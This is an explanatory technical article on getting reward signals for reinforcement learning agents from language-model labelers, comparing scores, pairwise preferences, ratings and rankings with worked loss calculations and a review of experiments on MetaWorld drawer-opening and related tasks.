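# Comparisons, scores and rankings: getting a reward signal from a language model for reinforcement learning

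## What is a language-model labeler, and what can it be asked for?

A language-model labeler is a language model that judges an agent's behavior during reinforcement learning, so that the agent can learn from the judgments. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error. Traditionally, the judgments have come from a formula that an engineer wrote or from people who watched the agent. Since 2022, researchers have also tried using language models such as GPT-3 or Gemini, which have learned from very large amounts of text to answer written questions in writing. A vision-language model also takes images or video as input, which usually makes it the better choice for judging a robot.

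### An arm, a drawer and a reward

One task in MetaWorld, a public collection of simulated manipulation tasks, is to open a drawer with a robot arm. Several groups have used MetaWorld to test language-model labelers. The program that controls the arm is the agent. At every step it receives a state, which describes the situation in 39 numbers. According to *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), these cover the position of the hand, whether its fingers are open, the position and orientation of the objects, and the location of the goal. The agent responds with an action of four numbers, three to move the hand through space and one to set the force of the fingers. Its rule for choosing an action in a given state is its policy, in practice a neural network.

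After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. In the standard definition, repeated in the *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the agent maximizes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The rewards therefore have to reflect whatever the engineer wants from the arm.

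The obvious reward is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. But an untrained arm moves more or less at random and may go a very long time without opening the drawer. Until it does, every reward is 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) warn in *PEBBLE* that such sparse rewards often fail to train an agent. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on sparse rewards in several environments. The agent opening a drawer, a relatively easy task, succeeded in every evaluation run, while an agent hunting a cow in the video game Minecraft succeeded in 15%.

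An engineer can write a denser reward that gives the agent a little for approaching the handle, more for gripping it and more again for each centimeter of pull. This is feasible in a simulator because the program holds the drawer's exact position. On a real robot, someone has to measure such quantities, and Lee and colleagues mention accelerometers on doors, thermal cameras for pouring and motion capture for tracking objects. Each extra term is also a guess about how to do the task. In another MetaWorld task, the arm must sweep a cube into a hole, but the official reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which sweeping does not require. Wang and colleagues suspect that this term explains why an agent learned worse from labels computed with the official reward than from a vision-language model's labels. Agents also find unintended ways to collect reward, a problem known as reward exploitation.

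### The preference loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took the formula out of the engineer's hands. A person who could never write down a reward for scrambling an egg can still watch two short clips and say which one looks more like it. Their method collects such judgments and fits a second neural network, the reward model, to them. Applied to the drawer, and with one later addition (step 5), the loop runs like this:

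1. The agent acts. The arm follows its current policy, and the computer stores what happened.
2. The computer samples pairs of segments from the store. A segment is a short piece of behavior: one or two seconds of video for Christiano and colleagues, a single image for Wang and colleagues.
3. The labeler, human or machine, judges which segment of each pair does better at opening the drawer.
4. The computer fits the reward model, adjusting it until the preferred segments tend to receive the higher total reward. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two summed rewards into the probability that the labeler prefers one segment.
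5. The computer relabels the old experience, replacing every stored reward with the new model's prediction.
6. The agent trains on with these rewards, acts again, and the cycle repeats.

In the 2017 experiments, the labelers were people, mostly contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per pair. Training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behavior for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

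Lee and colleagues later added relabeling. The 2017 agents used algorithms that learn from fresh experience and then discard it, because these cope better with a reward that keeps changing. Algorithms that reuse stored experience need far fewer steps in the environment, but every update of the reward model makes the stored rewards out of date. Relabeling fixes this by recomputing all of them, which takes little compute because the reward model is small, and requires no new labels.

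Christiano and colleagues got worse agents when they gathered all the labels at the start. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on forever. The early comparisons covered only part of the game, and the agent optimized for that part.

### Direct answers and distilled ones

A language model can do step 3 with little change to the other steps, but it needs input it can read. Wang and colleagues give it rendered images, even though the policy works from the 39 numbers. They first ask the model to describe and compare the two images, then ask for a verdict based on that text.

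Because a language model is always available, one can also drop the reward model and give the agent the labeler's answer as its reward. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward Design with Language Models*. One of their tasks was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, here the agent, accepts or rejects the proposal. The prompt to GPT-3 contained the task, examples of what the user wanted, a text version of what the agent had done, and a question asking whether this met the user's objective. A parser turned the reply into a reward of 1 or 0.

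This works well when an attempt lasts one step, but it is less practical for the drawer, where an attempt takes many. Wang and colleagues asked the vision-language model to compare 40 pairs after every 4,000 steps, up to a maximum of 20,000 pairs, which a run would reach after two million steps. That is one question per hundred steps, so asking at every step would take a hundred times as many. The alternative is to distill the labeler's answers by collecting a limited number of them, fitting a reward model to them, and using that model to compute the reward everywhere else.

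In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took distillation furthest by collecting all of the language model's labels before training the agent. The agent played NetHack, a dungeon game that displays short text messages, such as news of a killed monster. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared pairs of these messages from a dataset of earlier games. The researchers fitted a reward model to its answers and then used it to train the agent. They skipped the repeated labeling that Pong had seemed to require, counting on the dataset, which came from players of very different skill, to cover enough of the game.

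A drawback of distillation is that the agent also learns from the reward model's own errors. Chen and colleagues computed rewards for a single expert demonstration with the same kind of model at two points in training, after 512,000 and 942,000 steps. The two sets of rewards differed substantially.

Scores and comparisons can each be used directly as rewards or distilled into a reward model. To distill scores, one trains the reward model to predict them. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards agents directly with the outcomes of comparisons. The agents are language models that use tools to plan trips or write research reports. A judge model compares several attempts at the same request, and their ranking determines the reward. Each attempt is long and the judge evaluates it only as a whole, so the calculation that rules out direct questioning for the robot arm does not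 apply.

### Three requests, four segments

We can ask a labeler for a score for one segment, a preference between two, or a ranking of several. Suppose the camera has recorded four segments of the arm, each a single image.

- **A:** the drawer is shut and the hand is off to one side.
- **B:** the drawer is shut and the fingers rest on the handle.
- **C:** the drawer is a little less than half open.
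- **D:** the drawer is open, but the arm hides most of it, so that nobody could tell how far.

The labeler receives the pictures and the goal, "to open the drawer". The answers below are invented but plausible.

| Request | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score one segment from 0 to 1 | 4 | A: 0; B: 0; C: 0.4; D: unsure |
| Choose the better of two | 6 | A or B: no difference; A or C: C; B or C: C; A or D: D; B or D: D; C or D: cannot decide |
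| Rank all four | 1 | C, then D, then A and B level |

A score gives an amount. The first row shows that C is partway to the goal but still well short of it, which comparisons with A and B could not show, however many C won. The labeler could not score D, so the first row has no information about it. The comparisons easily place D above A and B because the drawer is visibly open, which is enough for those two questions. The ranking orders everything in one answer, but its placement of C ahead of D is a guess, because a request for an order gives the labeler no way to express doubt unless the prompt offers one.

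A rating is a coarser score that restricts the answer to a few named classes. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask for ratings in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. If the classes were bad, average and good, A and B would both be bad and C would presumably be average. A ranking can combine several answers. Zhang and colleagues build theirs from pairwise matches, as in a sports tournament, and their judge scores each of the two trajectories separately, so the formats mix in practice. The preference loop uses only a random sample of the possible pairs.

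The table contains one tie, between A and B, and one case in which the labeler abstains because it cannot decide, between C and D. A tie and an abstention mean different things, and researchers handle them in different ways. Christiano and colleagues kept ties, recording them as half a vote for each side, and threw out pairs that the human could not compare. Klissarov and colleagues let the language model choose neither message, and kept those answers as evidence that the two rewards should be close. Wang and colleagues use one reply, −1, for both "no difference" and "unsure", and discard the pair. That rule would discard two of the six comparisons above, including the tie between A and B, which is useful information.

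Wang and colleagues also make the robot transparent when they render the pictures, so that the vision-language model focuses on the drawer. Segment D would then be clear, but A and B would look identical, so the labeler could no longer reward the hand for reaching the handle. Wang and colleagues start the gripper close to the drawer, which leaves less reaching to learn.

### How language models took over the judging

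The first step concerned written answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned a language model on a mixture of preference labels from people and from another language model. Kwon and colleagues followed in March 2023 with their study of games and negotiations. A 2024 review, *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, calls it the first study to use large language models to design rewards for reinforcement learning agents. Kwon's agents were on average 35% more accurate, measured against the user's objective, than agents whose reward came from a conventional model. The tasks were small and could all be put into text.

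In October 2023, Klissarov and colleagues showed that an agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences reached a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score itself. Llama 2 never saw the screen. It relied on the game's own messages to describe what was happening, and most environments have no such messages. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues), from the same month, used images instead. Its reward was the output of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. A simulated humanoid learned to kneel from the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling", though only with the largest CLIP model available. CLIP produces a similarity number and cannot discuss what is in the picture, so its judgments were narrower than the written verdicts in the other studies.

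In 2024 Wang and colleagues kept the 2017 loop, with relabeling, but replaced the human labeler with a vision-language model that compared pictures. Across seven simulated tasks, including the drawer task, the only human contribution to each new task's labels was one phrase stating the goal. Chen and colleagues were still building on this design in 2026.

### The dispute over what to ask

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. That finding doesn't show that language models have the same trouble, but Wang and colleagues think they do, and call their raw scores noisy and inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues give a reason that applies especially late in training. Once an agent's attempts are all fairly good, their scores crowd together, say between 0.8 and 0.9, and differ by about as much as the judge's repeated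 scores for a single attempt.

Luu and colleagues think the field settled on comparisons too quickly. They argue that a single comparison carries little information, and that the labeler has to read two segments to produce it, which roughly doubles the input. They add that a model asked to choose between two equally bad segments often invents a difference. In the drawer example, it would pick a winner between A and B. Comparisons, unlike judgments of a single segment, can also be biased by order, because the labeler may favor the segment in a particular position. Zhang and colleagues, who prefer comparisons, guard against this by asking about every pair twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of questions.

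## How does each kind of label become a reward?

Training a reward model works in much the same way for every kind of label. The model predicts a reward for each step of a segment, and these add up to the segment's predicted return, written R below. A formula turns returns into a guess at the labeler's answer, and training adjusts the model to make the loss, a number that measures how bad the guess is, small. Only the formula differs between kinds of label, and it determines how much of the labeler's answer ends up in the reward.

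### Scores

Scores need almost no conversion. The loss is usually the squared difference between the reward model's prediction R and the labeler's score y, or (R − y)². If the labeler gives the half-open drawer 0.4 and the model predicts 0.1, the loss is 0.09 and training raises the prediction. This is called regression. Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline, asking the vision-language model to score single images from 0 to 1, where 1 means the goal is perfectly achieved.

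Training a reward model on scores becomes difficult when nearly all the scores are the same. Suppose the labeler scores 100 images from early in training and gives 95 of them 0 and the other five 0.4. A model that predicts 0.5 for every image has an average squared error of 0.238. If it changes to predicting 0 for every image, the error falls to 0.008. The model has removed 97% of its error without learning anything about drawers, and only the remaining 3% depends on telling the five images apart from the rest.

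Something like this seems to have happened to Wang and colleagues. They computed the learned reward along an expert demonstration of opening the drawer, where it should rise as the drawer opens, but it stayed at zero throughout. They suspect that most of the training scores were 0 and that the model had learned to predict 0 everywhere. This can happen even if the labeler makes no mistakes, because under that prompt a closed drawer should score 0, and early in training the drawer is nearly always closed.

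### Pairwise preferences

A preference contains no number to regress on. The Bradley-Terry model supplies a probability instead:

P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₀))

If the model predicts returns of 1.2 and 0.2, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.2) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so 101.2 and 100.2 also give 0.73.

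The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's answer. It is 0.31 if the labeler prefers segment 1 and 1.31 if the labeler prefers segment 0. Training widens the gap between the two returns in the first case and narrows it in the second. The size of the gradient with respect to that gap equals the probability the model gave to the other answer, so it is 0.27 when the label agrees with the model and 0.73 when it contradicts the model.

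The same loss can handle answers between a win and a defeat. Counting a tie as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes the loss in this example 0.81. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the two returns are equal, so training on a tie pulls them together, whereas discarding the tie leaves them unchanged. If the labeler can say how strongly it prefers a segment, one can use a soft label between 0 and 1. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this option for human annotators. A soft label of 0.8 makes the loss smallest when the preferred segment's return is 1.39 higher than the other's.

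Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on training language models from judgments of their written answers, derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a model of an imperfect judge. The judge perceives each option's true reward plus some random noise and picks whichever looks better. If the noise follows a standard Gumbel distribution, the judge's choice probabilities match the formula exactly. In this model, the judge errs most often when the options are close, picking the worse one 27% of the time when their true rewards differ by 1 and about 5% of the time when they differ by 3.

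If the labeler never errs, so that segment 1 wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the returns widens, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and no finite gap minimizes it. The size of the gaps in the finished reward then depends on how long the training ran and how smooth the network is, and hardly at all on the labels.

The order is easier to guarantee. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) proves that if the loss, summed over all labels, is below log 2 (about 0.69), the learned reward agrees with every label. For pairs, this is because each label that the model gets backwards or treats as a tie adds at least log 2 to the loss, so there can be none if the total is smaller. The condition is hard to meet. With 700 labels, the average loss would have to be below 0.001, and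 if two labels contradict each other, the condition can't be met at all.

### Ratings

White, Wu and colleagues developed the rating formula for human raters in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and Luu and colleagues later used it with a vision-language model. The formula converts a return into a probability for each class in three steps.

The first step rescales the returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the returns run from 1 to 6, a segment with a return of 5 gets a normalized return of 0.8.

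White and colleagues then sort the segments by normalized return and place the boundaries between classes so that each class holds as many segments as the labeler put in it. Suppose the labeler rated ten segments and called four bad, three average and three good, while the reward model gives them normalized returns of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.75, 0.8 and 1. The boundary between bad and average falls halfway between the fourth and fifth values, at 0.3, and the boundary between average and good falls halfway between the seventh and eighth, at 0.7. The counts match by construction, but the model may still have put the wrong segments in each class, which the loss is meant to correct.

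Finally, each class gets a weight,

exp(−k × (return − lower boundary) × (return − upper boundary)),

and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. When the return lies between a class's boundaries, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the weight exceeds 1. For every other class the weight is at most 1. The table shows the result for the segment at 0.8, with two values of the constant k.

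| Class | Boundaries | Weight, k = 1 | Probability, k = 1 | Probability, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Good | 0.7 to 1 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

White and colleagues include k, which they say models the noise in the human's labels, and set it to 30 when they illustrate the formula. Luu and colleagues print the formula without k, which is equivalent to k = 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model can express more confidence by spreading the returns further apart. Here the rescaling confines every return to the range from 0 to 1, so k alone sets how confident the model can get. With these boundaries, the model gives the best segment, whose return is exactly 1, a 0.43 probability of being good if k = 1 and more than 0.99 if k = 30. Luu and colleagues did train successful agents, so if their code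 follows the printed formula, a weak signal was enough.

A class's weight peaks when the return is in the middle of that class's range, but its probability doesn't always peak there, although White and colleagues say it does. In the example, the probability of "good" keeps rising until the return reaches 1. Training therefore pushes every good segment toward the top of the scale, every bad one toward the bottom, and only the average ones toward the middle.

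White and colleagues count absolute judgment as the main advantage of ratings over preferences, since a rater can say that both of two clips are bad. However, rescaling makes the reward partly relative again. They rescale over all the segments rated so far. Luu and colleagues rescale within each training batch, the handful of segments that the model learns from in one update. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a follow-up to the original method, also describes rescaling across a batch. In a batch with returns from 1 to 6, a segment with a return of 5 is rescaled to 0.8. In a batch with returns from 1 to 11, the same segment is rescaled to 0.4. The loss therefore pushes the segment's return differently in the two batches, even though its label is the same.

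A batch with only one class is worse. Early in training almost every segment is bad, so Luu and colleagues found many batches that contained only bad segments. The lowest return in such a batch still becomes 0 and the highest 1, but the class "bad" now covers the whole range, so the model gives it the highest probability whatever the returns are. In their drawer experiment, the reward model ended up predicting the dominant class for everything, much as the score model of Wang and colleagues had ended up predicting zero.

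Luu and colleagues responded with stratified sampling, which puts segments from every class into each batch, and gave the rare classes more weight in the loss. They also replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Stratified sampling only works once the agent has produced segments rated better than bad, because until then there are none to sample. It isn't specific to ratings, so it could presumably also show a score model the rare high scores more often.

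The choice of classes matters too. White and colleagues tried every number of classes from two to eight, three times each, with one of them rating a simulated running robot called Cheetah. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, and they suspect that with too many classes a rater loses track of what each one means. That explanation cannot apply to scripted labels, where more classes helped on one simulated robot and hurt on another. White and colleagues thought the evenly spaced boundaries used to script the labels might be the cause. None of these raters was a language model, so the best number of classes for one is an open question.

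### Rankings

A ranking of K segments implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, so a ranking of five segments gives ten. Each preference can then go into the Bradley-Terry loss as if the labeler had judged that pair separately.

The Plackett-Luce model instead treats the ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best segment in the group, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. Each choice has a probability of the Bradley-Terry form, but with one term in the denominator for each segment still available. The probability of the ranking is the product of these probabilities. With two segments there is only one choice, so the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) notes.

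Suppose a labeler ranks three segments whose predicted returns, from first place to last, are 1.2, 0.2 and 0. The exponentials of these returns are 3.32, 1.22 and 1.

- **Plackett-Luce:** the best segment wins the first choice with probability 3.32 / 5.54 = 0.60, and the next one beats the last with probability 1.22 / 2.22 = 0.55. The ranking has probability 0.33 and a loss of 1.11.
- **All pairs:** the three pairs have probabilities 0.73, 0.77 and 0.55. Their product is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17.

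The two differ because the pairs overlap. If the first segment beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must also beat the third, yet the pairwise loss counts that comparison as separate evidence. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), another theoretical paper, points out that under the Plackett-Luce model, comparisons are independent if they have no segments in common. A ranking of four segments contains six pairs, but at most two of them can be independent in this way. Splitting a ranking into all its pairs therefore overstates the evidence it provides.

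*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested whether the choice of formula matters for the agent. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked groups of three, four or five images from three MetaWorld tasks (opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button). One set of agents learned from the full rankings through Plackett-Luce, and another learned from rankings of the same size, collected in the same way, but split into all pairs. Each setting had five runs of 100,000 steps.

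Agents trained on the split pairs succeeded more often in six of the nine comparisons, and those trained with Plackett-Luce did in the other three. The largest gap favored Plackett-Luce, with 26% success against 7% on the button task with groups of five. Katkuri and colleagues present this as evidence that keeping the full ranking can help. But its p-value rises from 0.045 to 0.405 after correcting for the nine comparisons, so the gap is consistent with noise. The experiment does not show that the formulas are equivalent either, because with five runs per setting and success rates that varied widely between runs, it could have detected only a very large difference.

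Theory does not settle whether to split a ranking into pairs. Katkuri and colleagues cite a proof in *Principled Reinforcement Learning* that keeping the ranking whole uses the data more efficiently than treating its pairs as independent, but they also cite Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that a method based on splitting ran faster and performed better in practice.

Both methods assume a complete order, which a labeler may not have. In the earlier example, the labeler put the half-open drawer (C) ahead of the partly hidden one (D) with little confidence and ranked the two shut drawers (A and B) as equal. Brown and colleagues handle such cases with partial orders, in which each segment competes only against the segments the labeler placed below it. C would compete against D, A and B, and D against A and B, while A and B would have no competitors. If the labeler reports that it cannot separate C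 from D, one removes D from C's competitors and keeps the rest of the answer. However, training does not push the rewards of A and B toward each other, so the labeler's judgment that they are equal has no effect.

### What the labels leave open

Even with unlimited labels and no mistakes, several different rewards can fit the labels equally well. The table shows how three changes to the reward model's predictions affect each loss.

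| Change to the predictions | Scores | Preferences and rankings | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant to every step | Loss changes | No effect if the segments have equal length | No effect if the segments have equal length |
| Double every reward | Loss changes | Predictions become more confident | No effect |
| Swap the returns of two segments rated "good" | Loss changes unless their scores are equal | Predicted order flips | No effect |

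White and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in the last row, that ratings don't train the model to distinguish between two segments of the same class, and suggest starting with ratings and refining with preferences later. The middle row is mostly harmless because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But the scale of the rewards matters for algorithms that add a bonus for varied actions, because larger rewards make the bonus count for less. Both Wang and colleagues and Katkuri and colleagues use such an algorithm, soft actor-critic.

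### When episodes can end early

The constant in the first row can cause serious problems. Suppose an episode ends when the drawer opens, or after 500 steps if it never does. A reward model gives 1 for opening the drawer and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, an agent that opens the drawer at step 100 earns a total of 1, and an agent that never opens it earns 0.

If we add 0.01 to the reward at every step, the agent that opens the drawer earns 2 and the agent that leaves it shut earns 5, so the best policy is to leave it shut. If we subtract 0.01 instead, they earn 0 and −5, so the best policy is to open it as fast as possible. The original reward model and these two altered versions make the same prediction for every pair of equal-length segments, so such comparisons can't distinguish them, however many we collect. In a game that ends when the character dies, adding a positive constant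 rewards staying alive and adding a negative one rewards dying quickly.

If every episode lasts 500 steps, the constant adds 5 to every total and doesn't change how they rank. Many experiments use fixed-length episodes, sometimes for other reasons. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes because the ending gives away information about the task. If an episode stops when the robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling is bad even if no labeler has said so. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the labels.

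Where episodes must end early, the labels have to include something that determines the constant added to the reward at each step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) includes segments that end early and treats a finished episode as continuing forever with zero reward. A constant of 0.1 then adds 2 to the return of a 50-step segment that ends after 20 steps and 5 to the return of one that runs to the end, so it no longer cancels when the two are compared. The same paper advises researchers who force a fixed length in some other way to say what bias this introduces. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 pairs with synthetic labels to each dataset of human preferences to counteract the shift. Zeng and colleagues note that, in general, no single reward fits preference data best until one fixes the value of some reference option.

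### What perfect comparisons would reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which reward functions are consistent with each of several kinds of data, given an unlimited amount. For comparisons, the answer depends on what the labeler compares.

If the labeler compares whole attempts, and errs in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the labels determine the reward up to potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds γ times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one to each step's reward. Over a whole attempt these additions cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. Comparisons of whole attempts are therefore equally consistent with a reward that comes only when the drawer opens and one that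 also adds a little for every centimeter of pull and subtracts the same amount later. Both rewards have the same best policies, so the ambiguity is harmless in principle, though an agent may learn much faster from the second.

The additive constant is a special case. With γ = 0.99, giving every state a potential of −1 adds 0.01 to the reward at every step. But the definition requires a potential of 0 wherever an episode ends, which rules out adding a constant in exactly the tasks where the constant would change the best policy. In theory, then, comparing whole attempts that end at different times reveals the constant.

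If the labeler instead compares fragments of every possible length, the labels determine the reward completely, except for events that cannot happen. Skalse and colleagues get this result by allowing comparisons with an empty fragment, which has a return of exactly 0 and so serves as a reference point. Real experiments don't use empty fragments and compare segments of one fixed length, and Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on length to future work. The single images of Wang and colleagues come closest to determining the reward completely. If the labeler's errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, enough comparisons would fix the difference between the rewards of any two states and leave only an additive constant undetermined.

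These results also depend heavily on the labeler's errors. If a labeler picks the half-open drawer over the shut one 60% of the time, the gap between them is small, and if it does so 95% of the time, the gap is large. A labeler that is always right reveals only the order. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones, provided that the noise has exactly the assumed form and the labeler judges each pair many times. Language-model labelers may satisfy neither condition. If a model always gives the same answer for a pair, asking again adds nothing, and if its errors come from misreading a picture, their frequency is a poor measure of the size of the gap.

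The order alone is enough to find the best policy when actions have predictable results, but not when they involve chance. Suppose the arm can pull gently, which always leaves the drawer half open, or yank, which opens it all the way half the time and leaves it shut the other half. Every labeler agrees that open beats half open and half open beats shut. If shut, half open and open are worth 0, 0.4 and 1, yanking is better because it earns 0.5 on average, while pulling gently earns 0.4. If half open is worth 0.6 instead, pulling gently is better. Both sets of values produce the same preferences and rankings.

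A score could settle how much a half-open drawer is worth by giving it a number. Skalse and colleagues show that exact returns for whole attempts determine the reward up to potential shaping, without assumptions about errors. But a language model's score of 0.4 reflects how far along the task looks, and using it as a reward assumes that a drawer that looks 40% open is worth 40% as much as an open one. Someone who only needs the drawer open far enough to take out a spoon would score it much higher.

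## Do agents learn better from comparisons or from scores?

In theory, either format could work better. Two groups have tested both by training agents on control tasks, and they got opposite results. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on a vision-language model's comparisons and others on its scores, and the agents trained on comparisons did better on all seven tasks. A year later, Luu and colleagues found that agents trained on ratings did better than those trained on comparisons on six of seven groups of tasks.

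Both results can be right, because a model may be more accurate when it chooses between "bad", "average" and "good" than when it gives a number between 0 and 1. But the experiments also differed in their prompts, reward model training and number of labels per question, which could explain much of the conflict.

### Comparisons against raw scores

Wang and colleagues used seven tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, three MetaWorld tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a soccer ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole) and three tasks with soft or liquid materials (folding a cloth, straightening a rope, moving a glass of water without spilling). They trained five agents per method on each task, each from a different random start. Google's Gemini-Pro was the labeler on every task except cloth folding, where it did poorly and they switched to OpenAI's GPT-4V. A usage quota limited GPT-4V to 500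 questions, while the limit on the other tasks was 10,000 to 20,000.

Both formats used the same number of questions at the same points in training, the same reward network and the same learning algorithm. Both labelers described what they saw before answering. Besides the loss, the main difference was that the score labeler saw one image per question and the comparison labeler saw two.

Wang and colleagues also computed the learned rewards along expert demonstrations of the three MetaWorld tasks. The reward learned from comparisons was noisy, with many false peaks, but it generally rose as the task progressed. The reward learned from scores followed progress less closely, and on the drawer task it stayed at zero. The reward model therefore failed there, and we can conclude little from that result about the quality of the labeler's scores.

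That failure can't explain the other six tasks. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies for their view that raw scores are noisy, but those studies concern CLIP-type models, which can't write an answer. Wang and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence on written scores. One likely source of trouble is the prompt, which defined 1 as achieving the goal but didn't define 0 or 0.5. Since the model scored each image separately, it could use a different scale each time, a problem that comparisons avoid because they need no scale.

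Any experiment that compares formats also partly tests the prompts, because the way of asking matters even within a single format. When Wang and colleagues dropped the description step and asked for the preference directly, success fell on three of the four tasks they tried.

Some of the same researchers later applied the comparison method to fixed datasets, where the agent learns from stored behavior and can't try anything new. In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a drawer task using a dataset of purely random actions. The agent succeeded 91% of the time with rewards learned from comparisons, 99% with the true reward, and 19% with the same constant reward at every step. On a dataset from an expert agent, the constant reward gave 100% success, so an agent trained on good data can succeed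 even when the reward is useless. The study included a CLIP baseline, which succeeded 0% of the time on the random data, but no agents trained on written scores. It therefore shows that comparisons can be good enough, but not that they are better than scores.

### Ratings against comparisons

Luu and colleagues used the same three MetaWorld tasks and added ALFRED, a simulated household in which an agent follows written instructions such as "Pick up the mug in the coffee maker". The agent sees the kitchen from its own viewpoint and chooses among 12 actions, such as moving ahead or picking something up. They sorted 20 ALFRED tasks into four groups (picking up, putting down, cooling and cleaning objects) and reported results for these groups and the three MetaWorld tasks, seven in all.

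Gemini 1.5 Pro was the labeler for both formats. It answered up to 10,000 questions per method on each MetaWorld task and up to 1,500 per method for all of ALFRED. Each method had only three runs, and each MetaWorld evaluation covered only ten episodes, so small differences in MetaWorld mean little.

Agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons on the drawer task, and better on the other six. In ALFRED, the agents trained on comparisons barely learned. On the picking-up and putting-down tasks, agents trained on ratings also beat agents trained on the environment's own reward, which came only on success.

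Luu and colleagues attribute the ALFRED result to the small budget, which came to only 75 comparisons per task.

They also removed their two changes to the rating method of White and colleagues one at a time in MetaWorld, to see which mattered. Both helped:

- **Balanced batches.** Stratified sampling, together with extra weight for rare classes, helped most on the drawer and the sweeping task.
- **A different loss.** Replacing the cross-entropy with the mean absolute error gave the largest improvement.

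The mean absolute error is the sum of the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label. It equals 2(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gave to the labeled class. When a label is wrong, P might fall from 0.5 to 0.01. The cross-entropy would then rise from 0.69 to 4.61, while the mean absolute error would rise only from 1.00 to 1.98. A few wrong labels can therefore dominate training with cross-entropy, but not with mean absolute error.

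It is unclear whether this explains the gain. With the rating formula as Luu and colleagues print it and the class boundaries from the previous section's worked example, P always lies between about 0.22 and 0.43, and the two losses behave much alike over that range. Either their code uses a sharper version of the formula, or the improvement has another source. Label smoothing, another standard remedy for wrong labels, did not help on the drawer task.

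They also varied the number of classes on two tasks. Two classes worked best for sweeping the cube into the hole, three worked best for the drawer, and four gave worse results on both. They say this is because a cube is either in the hole or not, whereas a drawer can be partly open, and because the labeler's answers become less consistent with more classes. The people who rated a simulated robot for White and colleagues did well with three to seven classes, so Gemini seems to work better with a coarser scale than they did, though the evidence comes from only two tasks. If four named classes are too many, an open scale from 0 to 1 is probably worse, which would explain why scores did so badly for Wang and colleagues.

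### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Wang and colleagues | Luu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to comparisons | A score from 0 to 1 | A few named classes |
| Training on that alternative | Squared error, random batches | Mean absolute error, balanced batches |
| Training on comparisons | Cross-entropy | The same, with the original code |
| Labeler | Gemini-Pro; GPT-4V for the cloth | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
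| Runs per method | 5 | 3 |
| Better format | Comparisons on 7 of 7 tasks | Ratings on 6 of 7 groups, level on the drawer |

The simplest reading is that agents learn best from ratings, then comparisons, then raw scores. Nobody has tested that order in one experiment. Wang and colleagues didn't test ratings, and Luu and colleagues didn't test raw scores, so the order comes from comparing agents across two papers with different labelers and training.

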